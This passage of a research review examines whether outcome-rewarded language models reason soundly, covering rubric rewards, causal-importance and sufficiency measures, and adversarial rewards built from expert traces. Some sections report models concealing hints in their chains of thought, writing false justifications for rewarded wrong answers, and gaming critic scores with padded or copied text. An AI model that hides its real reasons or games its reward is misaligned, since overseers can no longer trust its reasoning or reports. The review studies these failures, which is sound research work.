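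An expert might also find this pair by trying simple functions. The pair works because both sides equal n + 2, which takes one line of algebra to prove. The solution's serious gap is that it doesn't prove that no other pair exists, which is most of the problem. A validity check that requires a complete argument would reject the solution for that gap, without any information about how an expert found the pair.

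### Where the sudden answers come from

To investigate the jumps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any written reasoning and recorded its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem collection. They included it for 83% of problems where the model had taken a miracle step and 63% of problems with the other types of unsound answer.

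Blind guessing cannot explain these rates. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues also doubt that the problems are easy, because on the harder collections the model gets under 20% right in a single attempt even when it reasons in writing. They think memory probably contributes. The model may have seen the questions and answers in its early training and so be able to recall an answer but not reconstruct the derivation.

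The probe does not prove this explanation. Having the right answer among 64 candidates is weaker than knowing it, and the model may arrive at its candidates through partial calculation that it never writes down. In one published list, for a problem whose answer is 468, twelve of the thirteen candidates shown are multiples of 13, including 312, 208 and 325. That looks more like combining quantities from the problem than retrieving a stored answer, although the model could be doing both.

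The gap between 83% and 63% also seems to rest on few cases, since the students labelled only 21 solutions as miracle steps. And if some answers are easier to reach by any means, those problems would show both more jumps and a higher rate in the probe. Mang and colleagues accept that the link is only a correlation. Problems newer than the model's training data would be a better test, because the model could not have memorized their answers. On either explanation, unsound attempts are right far more often than the range of possible answers implies, which raises the unsound share in the lucky-answer formula.

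### A rubric for each problem

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rubrics. The instructions it received call for 10 points, divided among stating a strategy, carrying it out and drawing the conclusion. They forbid separate criteria for particular methods, and they require criteria that a marker can observe instead of vague terms such as "rigor".

The sample problem in the instructions is to prove that four given points form a square. Its rubric gives one point for naming a strategy, six for establishing the properties that the strategy needs, and three for the conclusion. A solver may show that the four sides are equal and one angle is right, or that the diagonals are equal, perpendicular and bisect each other. Equal sides alone do not earn full marks, because a rhombus also has equal sides. The rubric specifies what the solver must establish and leaves the method open, whereas graders in *Unmasking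 Reasoning Processes* count how many standard steps a solution covers.

Other criteria target the six types of unsound answer. For example, they require a check that the conditions for an operation hold, evidence that covers every case, and an explicit link from one step to the next.

Gemini sees only the problem when it writes a rubric, so the criteria can't draw on a human expert's solution. But this requires Gemini to be able to solve the problem, so Mang and colleagues discarded problems where its answer disagreed with the reference answer, which left about 9,000 of 10,000.

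They then trained a small critic, the rubric reward model, to imitate Gemini's marking. Gemini scored solutions from 0 to 10, some of them its own and some by the small model, and the researchers balanced the sample across scores. The critic, which also started from Qwen3-4B-Base, first learned through supervised fine-tuning to read a problem, rubric and solution and write an analysis and a score. Reinforcement learning then gave it the reward

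R = 1 − |s_pred − s_target| / 10,

where s_pred is the critic's score and s_target is Gemini's. A critic that gives 7 where Gemini gave 9 therefore earns 0.8.

Mang and colleagues tested how well the critic detects unsound correct answers, counting any score below 10 as a detection. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The rubric critic reached 0.693. Another small model, given the list of six types but no rubric, reached 0.549, and an existing step-scoring critic reached 0.381.

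The rubrics may still be unfair to unusual methods, because a rubric could demand a property that a valid alternative proof does not need. Mang and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. They had people check 1,320 of Gemini's scores, and found 12 too high and 7 too low, but this shows only that Gemini applied its rubrics accurately.

### Rubric reward against outcome reward

For the main comparison, Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems for 200 steps. One received an outcome reward, and the other received the rubric critic's score, scaled to between 0 and 1.

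Mang and colleagues' main measure is verified Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts reaches the right answer with reasoning that Gemini accepts. Ordinary Pass@N requires only the right answer. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% with the outcome reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward. The gaps they report between the two measures imply that ordinary Pass@1024 was higher too, at 83.9% compared with 57.9%. So the rubric-trained model also reached right answers to some problems that the other model got wrong in every attempt.

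The mix of errors also changed. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to fuller derivations that give more opportunities for minor mistakes.

One example is a problem about a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the solver must find where it started. The outcome-trained model counted each of the three movements as an application, so it undid only two applications out of six. Its answer was right by coincidence, because applying the process twice returns every point to its starting place. The rubric-trained model proved this fact and deduced the answer from it, then added an unnecessary check in which it wrote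 (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Both solutions count as unsound, although the second does justify its answer.

The counts of error types exclude solutions to which Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that a rubric reward could not have corrected them. Human labels of a smaller sample include those solutions and show much less improvement. The annotators found 152 unsound solutions among the outcome-trained model's 403 right answers (37.7%), and 153 among the rubric-trained model's 457 (33.5%). A difference of four points could easily be chance in samples of this size. Rubric training did not reduce the number of unsound solutions, and its clearer benefit was an increase in sound ones, from 251 to 304. The unsound solutions may have become less serious on average, but the counts would not show this, because they treat a slip in an unnecessary check the same as a miracle step.

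### Gemini as teacher and examiner

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the critic, and determined which solutions counted as verified. A model trained to satisfy Gemini's criteria might therefore score well with Gemini without reasoning any better. The human labels provide some reassurance that Gemini was not biased towards the model trained on its rubrics. Of the solutions labelled sound, Gemini rejected about 17% of the rubric-trained model's and 16% of the outcome-trained model's.

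The judge was strict, though, and annotators accepted 93 of the 388 right answers that it had flagged as unsound. Mang and colleagues do not report whether these solutions used unusual methods. If many did, the verified scores would partly penalize departures from familiar routes.

Gemini missed only 9 of about 300 unsound solutions, but even a low miss rate matters when a problem counts as solved if one attempt out of 1,024 is accepted. At a miss rate of 3%, a problem with 30 unsound right answers has about a 60% chance of having at least one accepted, if the judge's errors are independent. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used human annotators and likewise found that unsound answers inflate Pass@N more than they inflate the accuracy of a single selected solution. The effect probably helped the baseline in this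 comparison, because the outcome-trained model produced 8 of the 9 missed solutions.

Model judges may do worse on other material. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared them with expert graders on real students' solutions. No model matched the expert's exact mark more than 38% of the time, and GPT-5.2 failed on 41.1% of the solutions. A second human grader using the same rubric came much closer.

The teacher's help is harder to discount, because the rubrics gave the small model information about each problem from a far stronger model, while the outcome-trained model learned only whether its answers were correct. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the value of rubrics from the value of the teacher. A direct test would have Gemini score solutions without rubrics. They rejected this as too expensive, estimating that ten solutions of twenty steps each would take about 200 calls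 per problem, compared with one call to write a rubric. Scoring each solution as a whole would take only about ten calls.

The two rewards also differ in how they score wrong answers. A wrong attempt with some good steps can earn 0.6 from the rubric critic but nothing from the outcome reward. The rubric-trained model can therefore learn from problems it never solves, which could explain much of the rise in ordinary Pass@1024. Mang and colleagues did not test a reward that gives every wrong answer zero and lowers the score only of correct answers with unsound derivations, which would be needed to isolate the effect of penalizing those answers.

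The critic's errors limit what training on its scores can achieve. Of the right answers it scored 0, 98.2% were unsound, but so were 17.6% of those it scored 10. Training cannot discourage the unsound answers scored 10 because they get the maximum reward. This fits the human labels, in which there were about as many unsound answers after rubric training as after outcome training.

The critic stays fixed while the solver improves. It was trained to grade using solutions by Gemini and the small model, so it could give too low a score to a derivation unlike either. In their limitations, Mang and colleagues warn that a fixed scorer may "undervalue novel yet valid reasoning", but they do not measure how large the effect is. A reward designed to check validity would then penalize departures from the teacher's usual methods.

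### Discarding doubtful successes

Process scores can also influence training without being part of the reward. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced PROF ("process consistency filter"), which keeps the outcome reward and uses a step-scoring critic only to choose which attempts the model learns from. In their main experiments, the model writes eight attempts at a problem and the filter keeps four, balancing right and wrong answers as evenly as possible. Among right answers, it keeps those with the highest average step score. The model learns nothing from a discarded attempt, so an unusual but valid solution may go unrewarded in that round but is not penalized.

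Ye and colleagues chose this design because adding the critic's scores to the reward led the model to raise its average score with verbose, repetitive steps. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 47.3% for the combined reward, 49.9% for the outcome reward alone and 51.7% for the better version of the filter.

They also tested the filter on 2,000 solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote before reinforcement learning. Claude, a model from Anthropic, judged 26.28% of the right answers to be flawed. When the filter discarded the lower-scoring half of the right answers, it removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would remove 50%, so the critic's contribution was modest. These figures imply that the filter discarded about 44% of the sound solutions, and that about 18% of the surviving right answers were flawed. Ye and colleagues warn that a critic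 biased towards certain reasoning patterns could filter out diverse but valid solutions. They did not measure whether the sound solutions the filter discarded were unusual.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8% of right answers from the outcome-trained model and 6% from the model trained with the filter, down from 26% before training. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came with the outcome reward alone. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' argument that such a reward favours sound reasoning on average, although the before and after figures come from different sets of problems.

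### Other counts, including newer models

Human judges found a much higher rate of right answers with unsound reasoning on olympiad problems. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the developers of DeepSeek-R1) examined solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 problems with definite answers. The models got 117 right, but only 49.6% of those answers had sound reasoning. For problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the figure was 0 of 13.

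Mathematics graduate students with competition experience made these judgements, and each label went through three rounds of review. The students had the official solutions at hand. In an early trial by Uesato and colleagues, access to such solutions drew some annotators towards the reference method. In the detailed results of *Right Is Not Enough*, 57.7% of the right answers from one source, OpenMathReasoning, have sound reasoning and 42.3% have flawed reasoning. The paper's introduction instead gives 57.7% as the share of flawed solutions.

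More capable models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 a set of 32 questions that their own small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. Human annotators rejected the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of the 25 from o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model whose terse solutions were hard to assess. These rates apply only to questions chosen for their susceptibility to shortcuts.

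In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step. Physicists read about three quarters of the solutions, two AI models debated all of them, and the lead author combined the results without seeing which side had proposed each label. He decided 16 of the 24 labels, so the count depends heavily on one person's judgement.

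Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight models to find errors in these solutions, with and without the correct answer. Providing the answer raised error detection by 30 percentage points in solutions with wrong final answers. In solutions with a faulty step but a correct final answer, detection fell by 8 points, though the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3. Gemini had the correct answer when it judged Mang and colleagues' solutions, but this probably helped little, since every solution in question ended correctly.

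In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) counted shortcuts, which are right answers that a model reached by search, guessing or similar means without a derivation that establishes them. Shortcuts made up between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers across the frontier models they tested. The share rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on olympiad-level ones and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. A panel of models identified the shortcuts, and Ren and colleagues checked its verdicts against labels from PhD-level experts on 300 solutions. The panel found only 61% of the shortcuts the experts identified, so Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. But their figures also imply that the experts accepted about a third of the solutions the panel flagged, so the true rates could be lower or higher.

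| Source | Solver and problems | Judge | Unsound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues | Outcome-trained Qwen3-4B, mostly competition mathematics | Doctoral students | 37.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning, mathematics | Claude | 26.3% |
| *Right Is Not Enough* | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, olympiad-style mathematics | Graduate students with official solutions | 50.4% |
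| Yeadon and colleagues | Three frontier models of 2026, hard physics | Physicists, an AI debate and the lead author | 15.6% |
| Ren and colleagues | GPT-5.5, hard mathematics, physics and chemistry | Panel of models | 21.0% |
| Ren and colleagues | Kimi-K3, hard mathematics, physics and chemistry | Panel of models | 11.0% |

These rates do not show whether newer models reason more soundly, because the studies used different problems, judges and definitions of "unsound". Ye and colleagues told Claude to count a skipped step as a flaw, but Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as an error. Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore slips that did not affect the answer, while Mang and colleagues put such slips in a separate category. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the rubric-trained model's proof with the slip in its final check would count as sound.

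Under Ren and colleagues' definition, whether a solution is a shortcut depends partly on its route. They don't count a method as a shortcut merely because it differs from the reference solution, and they accept any strategy that experts consider legitimate for the problem. But a solution must also use the skill that the problem was designed to test. In one example, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, about 200,162, tests nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplies runs of six primes until one matches. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. Yet the match proves the answer, since a number has only one factorization into primes. A validity check would accept this solution, so rejecting it for bypassing the intended method is a route penalty.

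They also measured the effect of discouraging shortcuts through instructions alone. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they told a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it could not derive an answer. Right answers by shortcut fell 7.3 points, from 9.4% of all problems to 2.1%, but right answers without a shortcut also fell 6.0 points, from 41.2% to 35.2%. By the reckoning in the opening section, the instruction is worthwhile only if losing a sound answer does less than about 1.2 times the harm of accepting an unsound one. The threshold would be lower if some of the removed shortcuts were valid searches like the one for the six primes.

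## Reasoning that the answer does not depend on: forty puzzle tasks under answer-only reward

Checking the steps of a solution can show whether they justify the answer, but not whether the model used them to find it. A model might settle on an answer before it writes anything, and then even a flawless derivation would have no effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined how an outcome reward affects whether the answer depends on the written steps. They also tested two remedies, only one of which uses expert traces.

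### Cutting the reasoning short and hiding the question

Their first measure, causal importance, extends a test from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which cuts a chain of thought short and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the missing text probably had little effect on it. Yu and colleagues track the probability of the answer, which also registers smaller effects. Let T be the number of tokens in the reasoning. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its original answer after the question and only the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all of them. Then

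causal importance = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)].

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. For probabilities a and b it equals H_b((a + b)/2) − (H_b(a) + H_b(b))/2, where H_b is again the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event. It is 0 if a and b are equal, and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose two models each write four equal pieces of reasoning about the sum of the first ten odd numbers and answer 100. The probabilities in this example are invented.

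| Reasoning kept | Probability of "100", model that works it out | Probability of "100", model that already has it |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| First half | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| First three quarters | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Causal importance** | **0.30** | **0.004** |

For the first model, the four divergences are 0.53, 0.53, 0.15 and 0, which average 0.30. For the second model, only the first cut makes a difference, and that difference is very small.

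The score also depends on where in the text the decisive idea comes. If the first model had its decisive idea in the second piece, so that the probabilities ran 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, its score would fall to 0.13. If it instead opened with four extra pieces that only restated the problem, its score would rise to 0.42. The measure therefore gives higher scores to slow starts than to early insights. A low score doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* points out that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful, and that reasoning that affects the conclusion can still be unfaithful.

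The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model can recover the answer from the reasoning. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears word for word in the reasoning, then give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and tell it to follow the reasoning and return the resulting answer. GPT-4o-mini does this once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Using GPT-4.1-mini instead produced almost the same scores.

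A model can only pass this test if its reasoning includes the necessary data. "Transpose the matrix and reverse each row" correctly rotates a matrix 90 degrees clockwise, but a reader who has not seen the matrix can't use it. Neither measure assesses whether the steps are valid, the answer is right, or an expert would have proceeded the same way.

### Results on forty tasks

Yu and colleagues took 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 automatically scored puzzles and exercises, including small sudokus, matrix operations, word sorting and geometry. They chose tasks that the open model Qwen2.5-3B solved some of the time, and preferred those with many possible answers. For each task, they trained the model on 20,000 examples using GRPO with an outcome reward, and allowed it up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

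Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model would have given nearly the same answers with its reasoning cut short. Tasks that started with high values tended to keep them, with a rank correlation between initial and final values of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

Some of the remaining reasoning was almost empty. On futoshiki, a puzzle where the player places numbers to satisfy inequality signs, the trained model wrote only that the player needs to solve the puzzle to find the numbers. Another model, Llama3.2-3B, ended up copying the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions.

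Each measure held steady or rose on more than half of the tasks, so an outcome reward does not always have this effect. Model size also seems to matter. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with low scores on most tasks, while sufficiency generally improved for one with 7 billion.

### Answering without reasoning

To find out whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained separate copies of the model to answer without reasoning, using the same examples and reward. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned finished about 5 percentage points less accurate, on average, than those that did not. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the models that reasoned finished 18 points more accurate.

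So on the first group of tasks the model did not need written reasoning to learn what it learned. Wen and colleagues' theorem helps to explain why the reward then failed to improve the text. Under GRPO, the average adjustment to a sound attempt is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

where p is again the share of sound attempts, α and β are the chances of a right answer from sound and unsound reasoning, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This gave the +1.22 in the four-option example. But if the model finds its answers independently of what it writes, α and β are nearly equal. With α = 0.65, β = 0.60 and p still at 0.2, the adjustment is only +0.08. The theorem still holds, but the outcome reward exerts very little pressure on the reasoning.

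The exception was a group of tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 points and both measures reliably increased. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Yu and colleagues suggest that where large gains are possible, the model has to reason better to achieve them. But the 50-point boundary may be peculiar to these tasks. When the researchers trained the same way on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, and both measures still improved, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

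One solution from that MATH run shows that these measures do not test whether reasoning is valid. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square standing on one corner, with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), most of which lies outside the region. It multiplies half the base of 6 by the height of 1.5 and also gets 4.5. Yu and colleagues present this as an example of longer and clearer reasoning, and a reader could follow it to the answer, but it is an unsound correct answer.

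### Expert traces, or a reward for reasoning that matters

Yu and colleagues' first remedy was brief supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and asked o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, to write solutions clear enough to teach a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to reproduce the reasoning in these expert traces, but not the final answers, and then trained it by reinforcement learning with the usual outcome reward. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

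| Expert traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy improved as well, from about 30% without traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

This is good evidence that expert traces help, but weaker evidence for a route penalty. Fine-tuning discourages departures from the expert's text only while it lasts, and the outcome reward that follows lets the model use any method. Two traces can hardly teach a method for every problem in a task. They may mainly teach the habit of writing out intermediate results, which a model could also learn from traces that used unusual methods. Yu and colleagues did not try such traces, so they cannot separate the effect of the expert's method from the effect of writing out intermediate results.

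Their second remedy used no expert traces. They added either causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward, with equal weight in the best-performing version. To save computation, they estimated causal importance from ten cuts instead of cutting at every token. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three more runs with the causal importance reward confirmed the accuracy result, although those models learned more slowly at first. They did not repeat the sufficiency runs because of the cost of querying GPT-4o-mini.

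A model can increase a sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore rescored the results after removing paraphrases of the question as well as the answer, and sufficiency still improved.

The matrix tasks show the intended change. One task asked for a clockwise rotation of 810 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees. The model trained only on outcomes wrote that the matrix should be transposed and the order of its rows reversed, which rotates it counterclockwise. The model trained with the sufficiency reward wrote out the transposed matrix, reversed each row and got the correct result.

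This weakens the case for requiring an expert's route. A developer who wants the model's reasoning to influence its answer, or wants others to be able to follow it, can reward those properties directly, and a model that finds its own method can still earn the full reward. Expert traces kept one advantage, since they taught the model something about the task. The added rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks that the model almost never solved.

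The added rewards also did not ensure sound reasoning. One task asks for the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of 1s and 0s alternate. For a string of five 1s followed by six 0s, the correct answer is 3. The model trained with the sufficiency reward answered −1, on the grounds that two patterns needed the same number of swaps. The model trained with the causal importance reward wrote long lists of apparently meaningless numbers, then answered 557. Such text can score well on causal importance because the answer is hard to predict until the final sentence. A validity check would reject both solutions.

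### A dispute over the causal importance reward

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group, object in *CRoS* that cutting text removes information as well as interrupting the derivation. The answer's probability may change because the model has lost a superficial cue, even if it was not relying on the reasoning. They found that training on measures based on such cuts could make reasoning less informative and reduce exploration and self-correction.

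The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model, on two ReasoningGym tasks and tested it on 500 problems from five others. Accuracy was 41.8% with the outcome reward alone, 43.8% with an added sufficiency reward, and 34.2% with an added causal importance reward. On new problems from the two training tasks, the causal importance reward lowered accuracy by only 2 points. The earlier finding that this reward preserves accuracy may therefore not extend to tasks outside training.

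Their alternative keeps every line of the reasoning but shuffles the order. If the answer becomes much less probable, the original order must have mattered. Rewarding this drop in probability among correct answers gave 46.8% on the five unseen tasks. That is 15 more problems out of 500 than with the sufficiency reward, a difference that could be chance, and 63 more than with the causal importance reward. This reward also needs no expert traces, but it would favor a single chain of dependent steps over an equally valid proof that treats several independent cases, because shuffling the cases lowers the answer's probability only a little.

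### Different answers, or different reasons

A route penalty tends to make a model's attempts more alike, and researchers often assume that variety helps a model learn. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that the benefit of variety depends on whether the reasoning supports the answers. They trained Qwen and Llama models under three kinds of weak supervision: very few problems, rewards based on partly wrong answer labels, and rewards derived from the model's own outputs, such as agreement with its most frequent answer.

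Trained on only eight mathematics problems, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum training reward after 55 steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302. At those steps, Llama had gained 10.8 points on a separate test, MATH-500, and Qwen had gained 29.7. Llama's attempts were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain its smaller gain, but its reasoning supported its correct answers much less often. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama had memorized many of the answers. They call the missing property faithfulness, but they had a language model judge whether the text justified the answer. That is closer to a test of soundness than a test of whether the text describes what produced the answer.

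They then measured variety only among responses whose reasoning supported the answer. In mathematics, science and graph problems, the model that generalized best had the most such variety. If variety among valid derivations helps a model generalize, a route penalty that removes it could worsen performance on new problems and reduce the chance of finding a new method. The comparison covers only a few models, which also differ in their earlier training, so it does not establish that variety causes better generalization.

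Rahman and colleagues also found a benefit from worked reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned a Llama base model on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or final solutions alone. When reinforcement learning used eight problems or majority-vote rewards, only the models fine-tuned on full traces improved substantially. Additional training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text strengthened the effect but could not replace the traces. The full traces contained almost four times as many tokens as the solutions, so the two groups trained on different amounts of text. As in the o3-mini experiment, the traces prepared the model for reinforcement learning, and no later reward required it to follow their methods.

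### Hints that models use but do not mention

Reasoning can also mislead by leaving out what determined the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints said that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, while others placed the answer in fake metadata or said that the model had gained unauthorized access to it. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. For the class of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

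Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an outcome reward on difficult mathematics and programming problems, expecting it to disclose more as it relied more on its reasoning. Disclosure at first rose by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on the other, but levelled off at only 28% and 20% despite much more training.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it disclosed the hint less than 2% of the time. It often constructed a false argument for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic cautions that its questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that a model may find it harder to omit its real reasons on tasks where it needs to write them out. Yu and colleagues' comparison with direct answering is consistent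 with this.

Disclosure rates depend heavily on the details of the test. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 open models and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints that changed its answer, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model. Across all 12 models, the average was 69.7% with one method of classifying responses and 82.6% with another. Both studies still found many undisclosed hints.

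Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river lies south of a salt flat and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Some models systematically answered "no" to both and changed their facts or standards to justify each answer. By a strict criterion, this happened on 13.49% of 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

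Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for illogical shortcuts in correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning tried one unsuccessful example for n = 2, claimed to have examined the constraints carefully, and correctly concluded that only n = 1 works. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step invalid. In all three pairs of models they compared, the version trained to reason at length took such shortcuts less often. Those versions learn largely from outcome rewards, so the result is further evidence that such rewards do not always make reasoning worse.

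A route penalty would catch the Putnam shortcut, because an expert's proof covers every n, but a validity check would catch it too. Neither is likely to detect that a model used a correct hint and then hid it behind a sound derivation. Causal importance is more likely to reveal this, since the model would probably still give the hinted answer with its reasoning removed. Yu and colleagues note that other researchers already use a similar measure, TRACE, to detect models that exploit reward flaws in mathematics and programming tasks.

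## Three rewards built from expert demonstrations, and what each one penalizes

Developers can use expert traces to build a reward for reinforcement learning, as well as to prepare a model for it. This is an option when they have worked solutions but no reliable way to check new ones. How the reward scores unfamiliar reasoning depends on which part of the model's output they compare with the expert's.

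Researchers proposed three such rewards in 2025. Fanconi and colleagues built R-AIRL (Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning), which trains a critic on entire reasoning traces. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov built RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), whose critic receives only final answers. Deng and colleagues built Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL), which measures how closely each visible step resembles the expert's.

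| System | Expert material | What determines the reward | What goes unscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | Full worked solutions | A critic's score for the reasoning trace | Nothing |
| RARO | Answers only | A critic's choice between the expert's answer and the model's | All reasoning before the answer |
| SRL | Solutions divided into steps | Text overlap between the model's next step and the expert's | Private reasoning before each step |

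These rewards differ in how they score a valid solution that the expert would not have written and a right answer that the model reached by luck.

### Why a critic trained on expert text learns style

R-AIRL and RARO both rely on adversarial training, in which a critic and a policy improve against each other. The critic learns to distinguish the expert's text from the policy's, the policy learns to write text that the critic takes for the expert's, and the critic then trains on this new text. Fanconi and colleagues express the contest as a single quantity, which the critic tries to raise and the policy tries to lower:

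average reward of expert traces − average reward of policy traces.

The simplest way to train the critic is to label everything the expert wrote as good and everything the model wrote as bad. Fanconi and colleagues reject this because it teaches the critic to recognize style. Suppose the expert is always right, the model is right 70% of the time, and the critic is given equal numbers of solutions from each. Sorting them by correctness alone identifies the source of only 65%, because most of the model's solutions are right too. If the expert's phrasing or layout consistently differs from the model's, the critic can use that difference to identify the source of every solution. Judging correctness helps the critic less as the model improves, and identifies the source of only 55% of solutions once the model is right 90% of the time.

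These labels mark a valid solution as bad if it uses a different method from the expert's, or if it uses the expert's method in the model's own words. They also mark a correct answer reached by luck as bad, but no worse than one reached by sound reasoning. The resulting reward penalizes departures from the expert's wording as well as the expert's route, and it does not favor sound reasoning.

### Labels that depend on the answer

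Fanconi and colleagues fix this by sorting the model's traces by their answers. The good group contains the expert's traces and every model trace whose answer agrees with the expert's. The bad group contains model traces with different answers and expert traces that the researchers deliberately corrupted. Both groups now include text in the model's and the expert's styles, so style no longer reveals which group a trace belongs to.

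For GSM8K, the researchers corrupted traces automatically by flipping an arithmetic sign, changing a number slightly or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For two multiple-choice datasets, MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions), they had ChatGPT-5.2 write a plausible argument for each wrong option.

An experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K supports the change. The trained model got 31% of problems right with labels based on the source and 56% with labels based on the answer. Adding corrupted traces raised accuracy by at most about 2 more points, but it made the critic better at ranking solutions. Given one right and one wrong solution, the critic scored the right one higher 62% of the time with source labels, 77% with answer labels, and 85% with answer labels and one kind of corruption. Across the same three setups, the correlation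 between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, while the correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

The critic reads a problem and a solution token by token. After token t it estimates D_t, the probability that the trace belongs to the good group. The reward for that token is the log-odds,

r_t = log D_t − log(1 − D_t).

A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, 0.9 gives +2.20, and 0.1 gives −2.20. The critic scores without access to the expert's solution to the problem, so it cannot compare the two routes directly.

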